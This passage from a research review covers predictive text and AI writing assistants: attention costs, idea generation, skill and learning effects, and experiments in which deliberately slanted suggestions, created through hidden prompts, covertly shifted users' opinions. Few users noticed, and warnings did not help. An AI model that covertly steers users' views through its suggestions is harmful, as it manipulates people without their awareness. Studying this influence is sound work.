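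A writer who lost 21 milliseconds to each suggestion would need to see about 2,000 of them to lose 42 seconds. The two studies can differ so much because they measured different kinds of reading. Meta's typists had the whole sentence in front of them, so they only had to check whether a suggestion matched it, not whether it was true or whether they wanted to say it. Chitnis and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if people wrote freely. The 21-millisecond average may also include suggestions that people never looked at, which would make reading seem faster than it is.

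Other measurements fall in between. Writers in the Smart Compose essay experiment spent about a quarter of a second on each suggestion they accepted, and Buschek and colleagues' email writers took 2.4 seconds to read and accept a single phrase. The figure from Meta's study is probably closer for "please let me know if you have any questions", since the writer only has to recognise a familiar phrase. Maria should take much longer to decide whether "I have too much on this week" is the reason she wants to give Tom, and if she doesn't, she probably hasn't considered it properly.

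Eye-tracking gives a more direct measure of attention. In *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, Li and Feit (2025) recorded the gaze of people who regularly used word suggestions as they copied and composed text on their own phones. When they checked the suggestions, they chose nothing 68 percent of the time. The software caused only about half of these failures. In 43.6 percent of cases, people typed a word by hand even though they had looked at the correct suggestion. Overall, checking the list slowed them down.

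On average, the human typists in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) spent about a fifth of their viewing time on the suggestion list. They checked it without choosing anything for 38 percent of the words they typed, and chose a suggestion for 18 percent. The researchers also built a computer model of a typist, which chose suggestions for 19 percent of words when it was rewarded for using them and 7 percent when only speed and accuracy counted. The comparison suggests, though only indirectly, that people use suggestions for reasons other than efficiency.

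Data from ordinary typists suggest the same. In *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed*, a study of 15,162 phone users, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) found that slower typists used suggestions more often and that this slowed them further. Quinn and Zhai had warned in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016) that suggestions "are not cognitively free", because people have to notice, judge and act on them. According to Chitnis and colleagues, Quinn and Zhai also found that people often preferred having suggestions even when these slowed them down, because typing then felt like less work.

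These studies of phone typing mostly concern single words, and they measure attention and speed, not ideas. A glance at a word list might interrupt a thought, or it might come when the writer had no thought to interrupt. The studies show that people can keep using a tool that slows them down, so the popularity of suggestions is poor evidence that they free attention for other things.

### Ignoring and resisting suggestions

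In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student programmers while an AI tool suggested code. The programmers never looked at about half of the suggestions, and they left more than three quarters of the rest unused. A typical look lasted about 0.9 seconds, though the researchers regard each one as a small interruption. A block of code may be easier for a programmer to skip than a sentence is for a writer, but the finding counts against the idea that inline suggestions always capture attention.

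Three of the 19 people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion. One disagreed with its suggestions in favour of social media, one found its ideas unoriginal, and the third, a trained writer, complained that its suggestions almost never matched the direction they wanted to take. In the film-review study, one participant deliberately ignored suggestions while working out a sentence.

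However, both writers protected their ideas from the software by working faster, which left them less time to come up with more. The trained writer began to "type so fast" that the assistant had no chance to offer ideas, and the film reviewer hurried to finish each point for fear that a longer pause would mean reading another suggestion. Email users have an easier option because they can turn Smart Compose off, but they first have to notice that the suggestions are getting in their way.

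### Students who developed their own ideas

The writer's own approach may matter more than the tool. In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation*, Umarova, Wise and colleagues (2025) asked 29 college students to write two reflective essays each, on subjects such as climate change and gun violence. They gave the students only charts of numbers, so that any ideas in the prose had to come from the student or the software. The software offered four possible next sentences for one essay and four questions meant to make the student think for the other. Both tools used GPT-3 and waited until the student pressed Tab.

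The researchers replayed each session with the student and used the keystroke logs to measure how quickly the meaning of the text expanded, as a rough sign of new ideas. They had expected the sentence suggestions to hold students back. The questions led to somewhat more expansion, but the difference between the tools was much smaller than the difference between students who actively looked for ideas and students who didn't.

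One student writing an essay on climate change received an awkward suggestion about efficient road networks. The student wondered what it might mean instead of accepting or rejecting it, then looked up how city planning affects the climate and developed the essay in that direction. At the other extreme, two students collected the questions meant to make them think, sorted them by topic and edited them into prose. One participant who had assembled a whole essay from the software's output read it properly for the first time in the interview, laughed and said, "This doesn't make any sense!"

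Other students began polishing bland early suggestions before they had a point to make, and some finished an essay without forming a clear opinion. These students gave their attention to more wording even with help, which is a problem for the defenders' hope that help with wording leaves more attention for ideas.

The comparison between active and passive students is partly circular. Umarova and colleagues classified sessions by whether the new ideas came from the student, the software or both, then compared how many new ideas the sessions produced. Sessions in which both contributed ideas would naturally produce many. Students who cared about the topic may also have worked harder with either tool. Above all, nobody wrote without AI, so the study can't show that sentence suggestions did no harm, only that they weren't much worse than questions.

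In a further test, the researchers changed the sentence tool so that it stopped for two minutes when it detected that a student was only repeating the tool's ideas. The one student whose results they show produced a similar amount of new material in much less time. A single case is weak evidence, but it fits the view that timing matters. In the main study, students could think for as long as they liked before asking for help, whereas the writers in *Reactive Writers* received it whenever they paused. Gmail's Help me write also waits for a request, so the students' experience may be a better guide to similar tools than to Smart Compose.

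## Experiments on whether suggestions change the writer's opinions

A suggestion that changes what people write might also change their opinions. Researchers can't establish this from logs and interviews alone, because people sometimes write things they don't believe. Researchers have therefore given people suggestions slanted towards one side of an issue, then asked for their own opinion in a separate survey.

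### Posts about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and four colleagues tested whether suggestions change a writer's opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that continued their text at the cursor, with suggestions that favoured social media for some participants and opposed it for others. Bhat and colleagues later analysed the logs from this experiment.

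The researchers created the slant by placing a hidden instruction before the writer's text. This didn't work reliably at first, because the model's suggestions switched to the opposite view when a writer argued firmly for it, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86 percent of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

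Independent judges labelled every sentence in the posts. Among people who wrote unaided, 28 percent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 percent that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Because the analysis compared odds, "twice as likely" probably means a rise from 28 to about 44 percent for the favourable assistant, not to 56. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, an effect size of 0.5.

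Some of this change is text the software wrote, so the later survey is better evidence about opinions. Of the people who had written unaided, 35 percent said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means a randomly chosen user of the favourable assistant would give a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen unaided writer about 56 times in 100. Opinions moved less than half as far as the posts did, so some people probably wrote things they didn't come to believe.

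Few participants noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Ten percent of those who agreed with the slant thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because they worried that stating a view would commit people to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, but the assistant had affected these answers too. The comparison between groups is still sound because the assistants were assigned at random, but the experiment can't show which individuals changed their minds.

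### Standardised testing and four political topics

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues filled this gap with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans in advance.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. Each suggestion was about 24 words long (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). A survey then asked for people's opinions, mixing in questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose. On a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social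 issues*), people who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those who had written unaided. Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range. It could move a person halfway from "not sure" to the next point, but not from one side of the debate to the other.

A third group read a list of AI-generated arguments for testing and then wrote without suggestions. Their opinions shifted less. The researchers conclude that the assistant's influence comes partly from leading people to put slanted views into their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, states only that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the influence. This more cautious claim seems right, because the list appeared once, before people began to write, while the suggestions kept appearing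 and continued whatever the person had just typed. Arguments may simply persuade people more when they are repeated and fit the sentence being written.

The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons, and the assistant now used GPT-4. According to Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on the other two. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's side, while those who wrote unaided did not move. The shift appeared among people of different political leanings. This suggests that the social media result was not peculiar to one topic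 on which few people have firm views.

### People who accepted nothing, and people who knew about the bias

About 30 percent of the people offered suggestions in the testing experiment accepted none of them. Dolan reports that this group's attitudes also shifted, but Williams-Ceci's wording is less clear. She told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean that these people shifted as a group or that the average shift remained when the researchers included them.

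If they did shift as a group, the finding is striking, because people who turn down every argument for testing are presumably more likely to have opposed it from the start. They should have ended up less favourable than the unaided writers, not more. It would also mean that people can't protect their opinions just by rejecting suggestions. The journalist Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, suggests that this is because noticing that a suggestion is wrong is a different skill from noticing that it has changed what seems worth thinking about. For example, someone who rejects a suggested sentence about fair admissions may still spend the next paragraph on that topic.

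In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who got no warning. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones help people resist misinformation. She now wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each suggestion.

Participants sometimes give the answers they think researchers want. The failure of the warnings makes this a less likely explanation for the results, because people who had just heard that the assistant was biased had little reason to think the researchers wanted them to agree with it.

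### A hiring decision

People more often use work email to assess a colleague or an applicant than to give a view on fracking. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, studied this kind of judgement in a preregistered experiment with 672 people. Participants read the résumés of Jennifer and John, two equally qualified applicants for a job as a financial analyst. They then wrote about 150 words on each applicant, without being able to see the résumés, while GPT-4o suggested short phrases.

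The suggestions about John were always neutral, while those about Jennifer varied by group. One group saw neutral phrases, another saw phrases that fit the stereotype of women as warm ("friendly and approachable"), and a third saw phrases about competence ("confident in financial analysis"). The phrases could be positive or negative, to match the sentence the participant had begun. Participants had to look at suggestions at least eight times but didn't have to accept any. They accepted 73 percent of those about Jennifer and seldom edited them.

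The suggestions changed the wording of the evaluations as the researchers intended. Compared with neutral phrases, competence phrases raised the share of words about competence by three percentage points, or about five extra words per evaluation. Participants then compared the applicants on a seven-point scale. Those who saw competence phrases rated Jennifer 0.39 points less warm than the neutral group did, and those who saw stereotypical phrases rated her 0.35 points warmer. Ratings of her competence changed less. Stereotypical phrases lowered the rating of her technical skill by 0.28 points, but the 0.22-point rise with competence phrases could be due to chance.

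The decisions themselves barely changed:

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Would hire Jennifer | Average salary for Jennifer | Average salary for John | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.5% | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Warm | 39.7% | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Competent | 44.6% | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in hiring. The evidence that competence phrases reduced the salary gap is also weak. Liu and colleagues report that these phrases eliminated the gap because it was not statistically significant in that group, but this doesn't show that it differed reliably from the gap in another group. The published averages and test results imply that the gap was $628 smaller with competence phrases than with neutral ones, with a margin of error of about $880 either way, so this difference could also be due to chance. If the wording determined the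 salary, the warm phrases should have widened the gap, but the gap was smaller with them than with the neutral phrases.

Even the change in the ratings is weaker evidence of a changed opinion than it looks, because participants could see their written evaluations while they rated the applicants. The researchers had told them to treat these evaluations as notes, so someone who had written "friendly and approachable" might have copied that judgement into the ratings without forming a new impression. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' survey asked for an opinion on the issue, which is harder to copy from an essay, although people could still remember what they had written.

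The participants were not recruiters, and no applicant's job depended on them, but the experiment suggests that people can adopt the software's description without much change in their decision. If the result carries over to email, a manager who accepts the suggestion "a bit of a perfectionist" in a message about an applicant might not change her own decision, but the message could affect the decision of a colleague who reads it.

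### Self-persuasion

These researchers favour an explanation called self-persuasion, in which people come to believe something because they have said or written it. Liu and colleagues refer to the "saying-is-believing" effect, the finding that people who argue for a position they don't hold tend to move towards it.

Williams-Ceci described three versions of the idea to Dolan. Suppose Maria has no settled view on whether her team should move to a new office, and she accepts the suggested words "I'm worried about the cost" in an email to Tom. According to cognitive dissonance theory, she may feel uneasy about having written something she didn't quite believe, and change her opinion to match. Self-perception theory predicts that she will work out her view from her behaviour, as an observer would. She remembers the email and concludes that she must be against the move. In the third version, biased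 scanning, writing about the cost keeps it on her mind, so she thinks of the advantages less easily when someone next asks for her opinion.

Williams-Ceci acknowledges that the experiments were not designed to decide between these versions. Older research doesn't settle the matter either. When 39 laboratories repeated a classic dissonance experiment with 4,898 people, writing against one's own view affected attitudes more than writing a neutral essay did. But dissonance theory also predicts that attitudes change more when people feel free to choose what they write, and the laboratories found no significant difference.

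Self-persuasion would explain why suggestions had more influence than a list of the same arguments. It doesn't explain as well why suggestions influenced people who accepted none of them, since those people never wrote the software's words. They may have written similar things in their own words, or the suggestions may have persuaded them as any argument might. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments were the main cause in their experiment, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence rather than gradually. But the assistant could help write the first sentence too, so this doesn't rule out persuasion by argument.

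### Steering a judgement and thinking less

These experiments give good evidence that slanted suggestions steer people's judgement, at least for a few minutes. None of the three studies measured how much anyone thought, so they don't test the claim, often made by critics, that people who use predictive text think less.

A change of opinion is a poor measure of how much a writer has thought. In a Science News example, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. One person might accept this with a glance and later report a more liberal view. Another might stop, consider for the first time whether an execution is cruel in the constitutional sense, and change her mind as a result. Both would move half a point on the survey, although the second had thought more than she would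 have without the suggestion.

People could also think less without any change in their average opinion. If a balanced assistant gave everyone reasons on both sides, and nobody looked for their own, average opinion would not shift and an experiment of this kind would find no effect. The studies of social media and political topics compared slanted suggestions with unaided writing and had no group with a balanced assistant. In the hiring experiment, the comparison group also had suggestions.

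Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant's slant was stronger in posts written in less than 160 seconds (a difference of 0.38 on their scale) than in posts that took four to six minutes (0.20). Taking time to think may protect people from the assistant's influence. But accepting suggestions also makes writing faster, so the quick writers may have finished sooner because they let the assistant write more of the post. Haste doesn't explain the whole influence, since the slower writers were still affected.

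Liu and colleagues measured how long people looked at suggestions. The average was 11.0 seconds for the competence phrases about Jennifer and 8.9 for the neutral ones, but the times varied so widely that the difference means little. The researchers speculate that people stopped to reconcile an unexpected description with their first impression. If so, the slanted suggestions made people think more.

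A better test would record the reasoning itself. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that come closer to this, though they used conversations instead of suggestions. Participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more open to persuasion. Many thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion, so they saw no point in trying to change its mind.

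Arguing back is a kind of thinking that researchers can count, and in this result less arguing back went with a larger change of opinion. The result may not apply to predictive text, because the writer has nobody to argue with. People may also object silently, which a count would miss. But researchers could adapt the method by asking writers to list every consideration that came to mind, for and against, and comparing the lists of people who wrote with balanced suggestions, slanted suggestions or none.

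### How far the results apply to email

Google does not instruct Smart Compose to oppose fracking, and Jakesch and colleagues expect the suggestions from most real products to be less slanted than those in their experiment. They also had trouble creating the slant, because GPT-3 tended to continue the writer's own argument without intervention. This further supports the defenders, since an ordinary assistant may more often strengthen a view the writer has already begun to express than replace it.

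Mor Naaman, the senior author of both opinion studies, replies in the Cornell press release that deliberate bias has become "a very plausible scenario". Models can also have a slant that nobody intended. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The models still shifted the posts in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. By contrast, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side on the question.

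These two studies concern tools that write or rewrite whole texts, and they measured the slant of the text rather than the writer's opinion. They show that unintended slants exist, but not that they change anyone's mind. In email, the more likely slant is towards agreement, as in the early Smart Reply system and the "I agree!" suggestions that Fu and colleagues' participants saw. Nobody has tested whether accepting "Sounds like a great plan" makes a person think better of the plan.

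A 24-word suggestion can include both a claim and a reason, whereas Smart Compose usually offers a few words, and only when their predicted probability is high. The results therefore apply better to drafting tools, and to the longer suggestions that email programs may offer in future, than to Smart Compose.

Opinions in email could be easier or harder to move than opinions on politics. Maria has probably never thought about the office move before Tom asks, so she has no established view to protect. But she knows her team, and she'll have to defend her answer to Tom and live with the result. The participants had none of these reasons to be careful. Jakesch and colleagues paid theirs $1.50 for about six minutes' work, which rewarded finishing quickly.

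No one knows how long the change lasts, either. The second political experiment measured opinions weeks before the task but not weeks after it, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their own experiment was probably temporary. A brief shift can still matter if Maria sends her answer while it lasts. People also use email tools every day, so the effects might add up, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions.

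For many emails, none of this matters. Science News concedes that such influence may be unimportant in a "banal email", and when Maria writes to arrange a meeting for Thursday at three, she has no opinion for the software to change. The risk lies in messages she writes while still making up her mind. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. The theories of writing support that order, but it doesn't guarantee that the final text will reflect what the writer thought. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each. An AI model then wrote its own version from one of these, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their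 opinion, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time.

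## Studies of memory and skill after the assistance is taken away

If predictive text weakens people's ability to write, the weakness should appear when they write without it. A direct test needs two similar groups, only one of which uses the tool for a while. Both groups then write unaided, and researchers compare them:

effect on skill = average unaided score of people who used the tool − average unaided score of people who didn't.

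Better work with the tool can't replace a test without it, because the software did part of the work. Suppose Maria's emails would score 5 out of 10 unaided and 7 with a drafting tool. A year later, the tool has improved and she is out of practice, so her emails score 8 with it and 4 without it. Anyone who saw only the emails she sent with the tool would think she had become a better writer.

Something similar seems to have happened in mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared students' results on word problems before and after the release of ChatGPT. Scores fell in supervised tests, where students couldn't use AI, and appeared to rise in unsupervised ones. Other things may have changed between those years, but anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have missed the decline. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found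 the same problem on a smaller scale. People solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Predictions based on their scores with help overestimated how well they would do alone.

A low unaided score can mean that someone has lost a skill or that they never acquired it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, distinguishes offloading a task from offloading practice. An experienced manager could hand over a hundred routine emails and lose no skill, while a new employee who did the same might never learn to write them. "Erosion" suggests the loss of an existing skill, but most of the experiments below taught people something new, so they are better evidence about whether assistance keeps people from learning.

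### Brain activity and memory for one's own essay

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) studied 54 people writing essays. They assigned 18 to use ChatGPT, 18 to use a search engine and 18 to use no tools, and each person kept the assigned method for three sessions. Only 18 people completed a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

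While people wrote, the researchers recorded their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. They then calculated "connectivity", meaning how closely the signals at different electrodes were statistically related. The unaided writers had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, followed by the search-engine users and then the ChatGPT users. When former ChatGPT users wrote unaided in the fourth session, their connectivity was still reduced in the alpha and beta frequency ranges. The researchers call the supposed lasting harm "cognitive debt".

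ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from essays they had finished only minutes earlier, and they felt less ownership of them. Given the generation effect, we would expect people to have poor recall of words that software produced. Members of the search-engine group had outside help with content but presumably wrote most of their own sentences, and they could quote their essays about as well as the unaided writers. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their comment on Kosmyna and colleagues' paper, point out that this result doesn't fit the idea of a debt that grows with the amount of outside help.

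People may also remember their argument even if they cannot repeat a sentence from it. According to Stanković and colleagues, the researchers also asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers. Email senders usually need to remember only the argument, since they can look up the wording.

The connectivity results are harder to interpret than the recall results. Weaker connectivity shows that the signals were less closely related while people performed that task. It doesn't show brain damage or a loss of intelligence, and it doesn't directly measure how much someone thought. Someone using ChatGPT spends part of the session typing questions, reading answers and copying text, so their brain activity is likely to differ from that of someone composing sentences. Stanković and colleagues add that differences in connectivity may reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy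 or lower motivation. The researchers acknowledge on their website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that they did not divide the essay task into stages such as idea generation and writing. The recordings therefore can't show whether ChatGPT users thought less about what to say or only worked less on the wording.

Even the comparison between groups is less clear than it sounds, because the researchers counted a connection as significant for one group if it was reliably stronger there than in another group. A group with few significant connections might therefore still have had strong connectivity overall. In the beta range, Stanković and colleagues counted more significant connections for the ChatGPT users than for the unaided writers.

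Sample size is another weakness. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study would have needed about 159 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Even the more usual 80 percent chance would have required roughly 100. Some analyses of particular essay topics compared only two to four essays per group.

The number of statistical tests makes this worse. The researchers ran up to 1,000 on the EEG data, without clearly explaining how they chose them. If none of the differences were real, tests with the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce about

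1,000 × 0.05 = 50

significant results by chance. Researchers can correct for this, and Kosmyna and colleagues state that they did so where they made multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not establish whether they had done it consistently.

The fourth session is the weakest part of the study, though it should have been the most informative because it took ChatGPT away from people who had been using it. Everyone who had been writing unaided switched to ChatGPT, so the former ChatGPT users could not be compared with people writing unaided for a fourth time. Participants also returned to essay questions they had seen before, which may have changed how they worked. The paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other on memory. In the results, former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just switched to ChatGPT, but the discussion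 gives the opposite result.

Kosmyna and colleagues call the study preliminary on their website and warn that its findings may not apply beyond essay writing in education. The study gives reasonable evidence that people remember little of the wording of an essay ChatGPT helped them write, but it has not established that they write or think less well afterwards.

### Practising cover letters with an AI tool

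Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, ran a much larger test of writing skill. In their first experiment, 2,238 people recruited online first improved a badly written cover letter for a job application, then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making it easy for the reader to respond. One group then practiced by rewriting a second letter with an AI tool that instantly revised text according to these principles. Another group rewrote the same letter alone, and a third did not practice. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI. Copying and pasting were disabled, and there was a reward for doing well.

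People who had practised with AI wrote better letters in the final test than people who had practised alone. They were still ahead a day later, when 87 percent of participants returned for another test. The researchers had planned the experiment and its main analysis in advance.

A further experiment with 2,003 people tested why. This time the third group read an AI-rewritten letter they could not edit, rather than having no practice. They improved as much as the people who had used the tool. The table gives the differences between groups, in standard deviations, and a positive number means the group named first did better.

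| Comparison | Same day | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: practice with AI, compared with practice alone | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| First experiment: practice with AI, compared with no practice | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Further experiment: practice with AI, compared with practice alone | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Further experiment: reading an AI example, compared with practice alone | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Lira and colleagues conclude that the tool taught by example. Abstract advice such as "use fewer words" becomes much clearer when someone sees a wordy letter cut down. In the first experiment, the AI group learned more than the people who practised alone, even though they spent slightly less time practising, typed about a quarter as much and reported less effort. A day later, the people who had practised alone wrote no better than those who hadn't practised at all.

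This is a serious problem for the argument that unaided writing is valuable because it takes effort. Most people find that argument intuitive. When Lira and colleagues showed 150 people the design of the first experiment, 65 percent predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

The size of the benefit is less certain. GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so people who had seen the tool's work had seen what the scoring rewarded. Its scores did agree with those of two trained raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other. But the advantage looked smaller when other readers chose which of two letters was more likely to earn an interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for letters by people who had practised alone. An effect of 0.38 would imply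 that the AI group wins about 61 percent of direct comparisons with the group that practised alone, but the researchers drew the pairs from all three groups.

Another of their experiments, with 2,997 people, compared the AI tool with better alternatives than solitary practice. Some people revised a letter with the AI tool, some with comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor, and some with tips and examples they found on Google. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. In the unaided test that followed, the AI group scored 0.46 standard deviations above the Google group and 0.20 above the editor group. However, readers choosing between letters did not prefer those by the AI group to those by the editor group.

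The task was also narrow. Participants rewrote a letter they were given, so they didn't have to decide what the applicant should say. The experiments therefore tested wording and organisation, whereas Maria's trouble with Tom's request is finding her real objection. Participants also used the tool only once, after a lesson and with a test of their own writing ahead of them. People who use drafting tools at work usually have no such lesson or test. Lira and colleagues say the effects of repeated use remain unknown.

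### Learning from an essay written with AI

Using AI can improve a person's text without increasing their knowledge of its subject. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024), 117 university students had two hours, without help, to read about AI and teaching methods and then write an essay in English, their second language, on education in 2035. They then had another hour to revise it. One group could consult ChatGPT, one could chat with an expert in academic writing, one had software that checked their writing, and one had no extra help.

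The ChatGPT group improved its essays by about two points more than each of the other three groups, including the one with the human expert. But the four groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about AI in education, or in how well they answered questions about AI in healthcare, a related topic used to test whether their knowledge transferred.

The study illustrates why the finished text is a poor measure of learning, but it's weak evidence that ChatGPT did harm. The knowledge tests had only ten questions each and the groups had 25 to 35 members, so the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Everyone had spent two hours reading and writing unaided before the help began, which left less for the final hour to change. The students also didn't write another essay without help, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about writing skill.

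The "metacognitive laziness" in the paper's title is the idea that students may let AI take over planning and checking their work. In the activity logs, ChatGPT users tended to move between the chatbot and their essay, while students without help more often returned to the reading and the instructions. Yet the ChatGPT group looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often overall than the group without help, and did no less planning or monitoring by the researchers' measures. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no well-developed measure of metacognitive laziness.

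Students with AI learned more in a newer experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. AI was allowed in some rooms and forbidden in others. Everyone then took a test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help.

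Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The test had five questions, so the gap was about a third of a question. A week later it was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations). The AI group's unaided essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. The essay result deserves less confidence than the test scores, because Contractor and Reyes wrote in the July version of their paper that essay quality "changes little", and the 0.24 figure comes from the October version.

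The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Many asked ChatGPT to explain things, and at least in this task, the explanations seem to have taught them more than the extra writing would have. But their second essays may have been better because they knew more about gene editing, so the study shows little about whether they became better at writing.

Contractor and Reyes also compared students who used AI in different ways. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept some of their gain on the tests. Critics would predict this pattern. However, only 9 percent of the AI users, probably about seven students, had it write for them. They had also chosen how to use the tool, so they may have been less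 interested in the topic to begin with.

### Other skills, and a meta-analysis of feedback

Experiments with other tasks also give mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils with unrestricted AI did better than the comparison group during practice but worse once the AI was taken away. A version of the tutor designed to guide pupils largely prevented this harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with AI at first. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, the AI group solved 76 percent and the others 89 percent. The AI group also skipped more problems, so reduced patience may explain part of the gap.

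*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI assistance scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards than those who did not. As with the essays, people who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn less than people who engaged with its answers, although participants chose their own approach rather than being assigned one.

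Other work-related experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people had to find the root cause of a problem, with or without an AI assistant, then answer questions about the task without AI. Earlier access to AI did not detectably lower anyone's later performance, and it slightly improved that of people with less education. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues that is closer to writing at work, in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers did better on unaided work after using it, while junior lawyers did not. The experiment covers only one profession, but its result goes against the expectation that people who delegate drafting will get worse at it.

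All these follow-up tests came soon after the help ended. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that poor scores in such tests "do not by themselves establish durable skill loss". Someone who has just lost a helpful tool may score poorly because they are annoyed or slow to readjust, and could be back to normal the next day. Gains may also be temporary, although those found by Lira and colleagues lasted at least a day and those found by Contractor and Reyes lasted a week.

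Meta-analysis has so far addressed a related question, whether feedback from software makes students write better. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (Scherer, Graham and Busse, April 2026) combined studies of tools ranging from older grammar and spelling checkers to generative AI, and considered both surface features, such as spelling, and deeper ones, such as structure, content and coherence. It found no statistically significant effects of feedback from ChatGPT, and only a small transfer of learning to new writing tasks. These results are a reason to be less optimistic than the cover-letter experiments suggest. But a student who gets comments on a draft still has to write the draft and decide what to change, so the results can't show what happens to people who let software write their emails.

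### Predictive text and spelling

The longest-running test of predictive text itself is in spelling, because children have used it on phones and in classrooms for years. In *Use of predictive text in text messaging*, Waldron, Wood and Kemp followed primary pupils, secondary pupils and university students for a year. Users of predictive text were no more or less likely than others to use texting abbreviations, but secondary pupils who used it made more genuine spelling errors than those who didn't.

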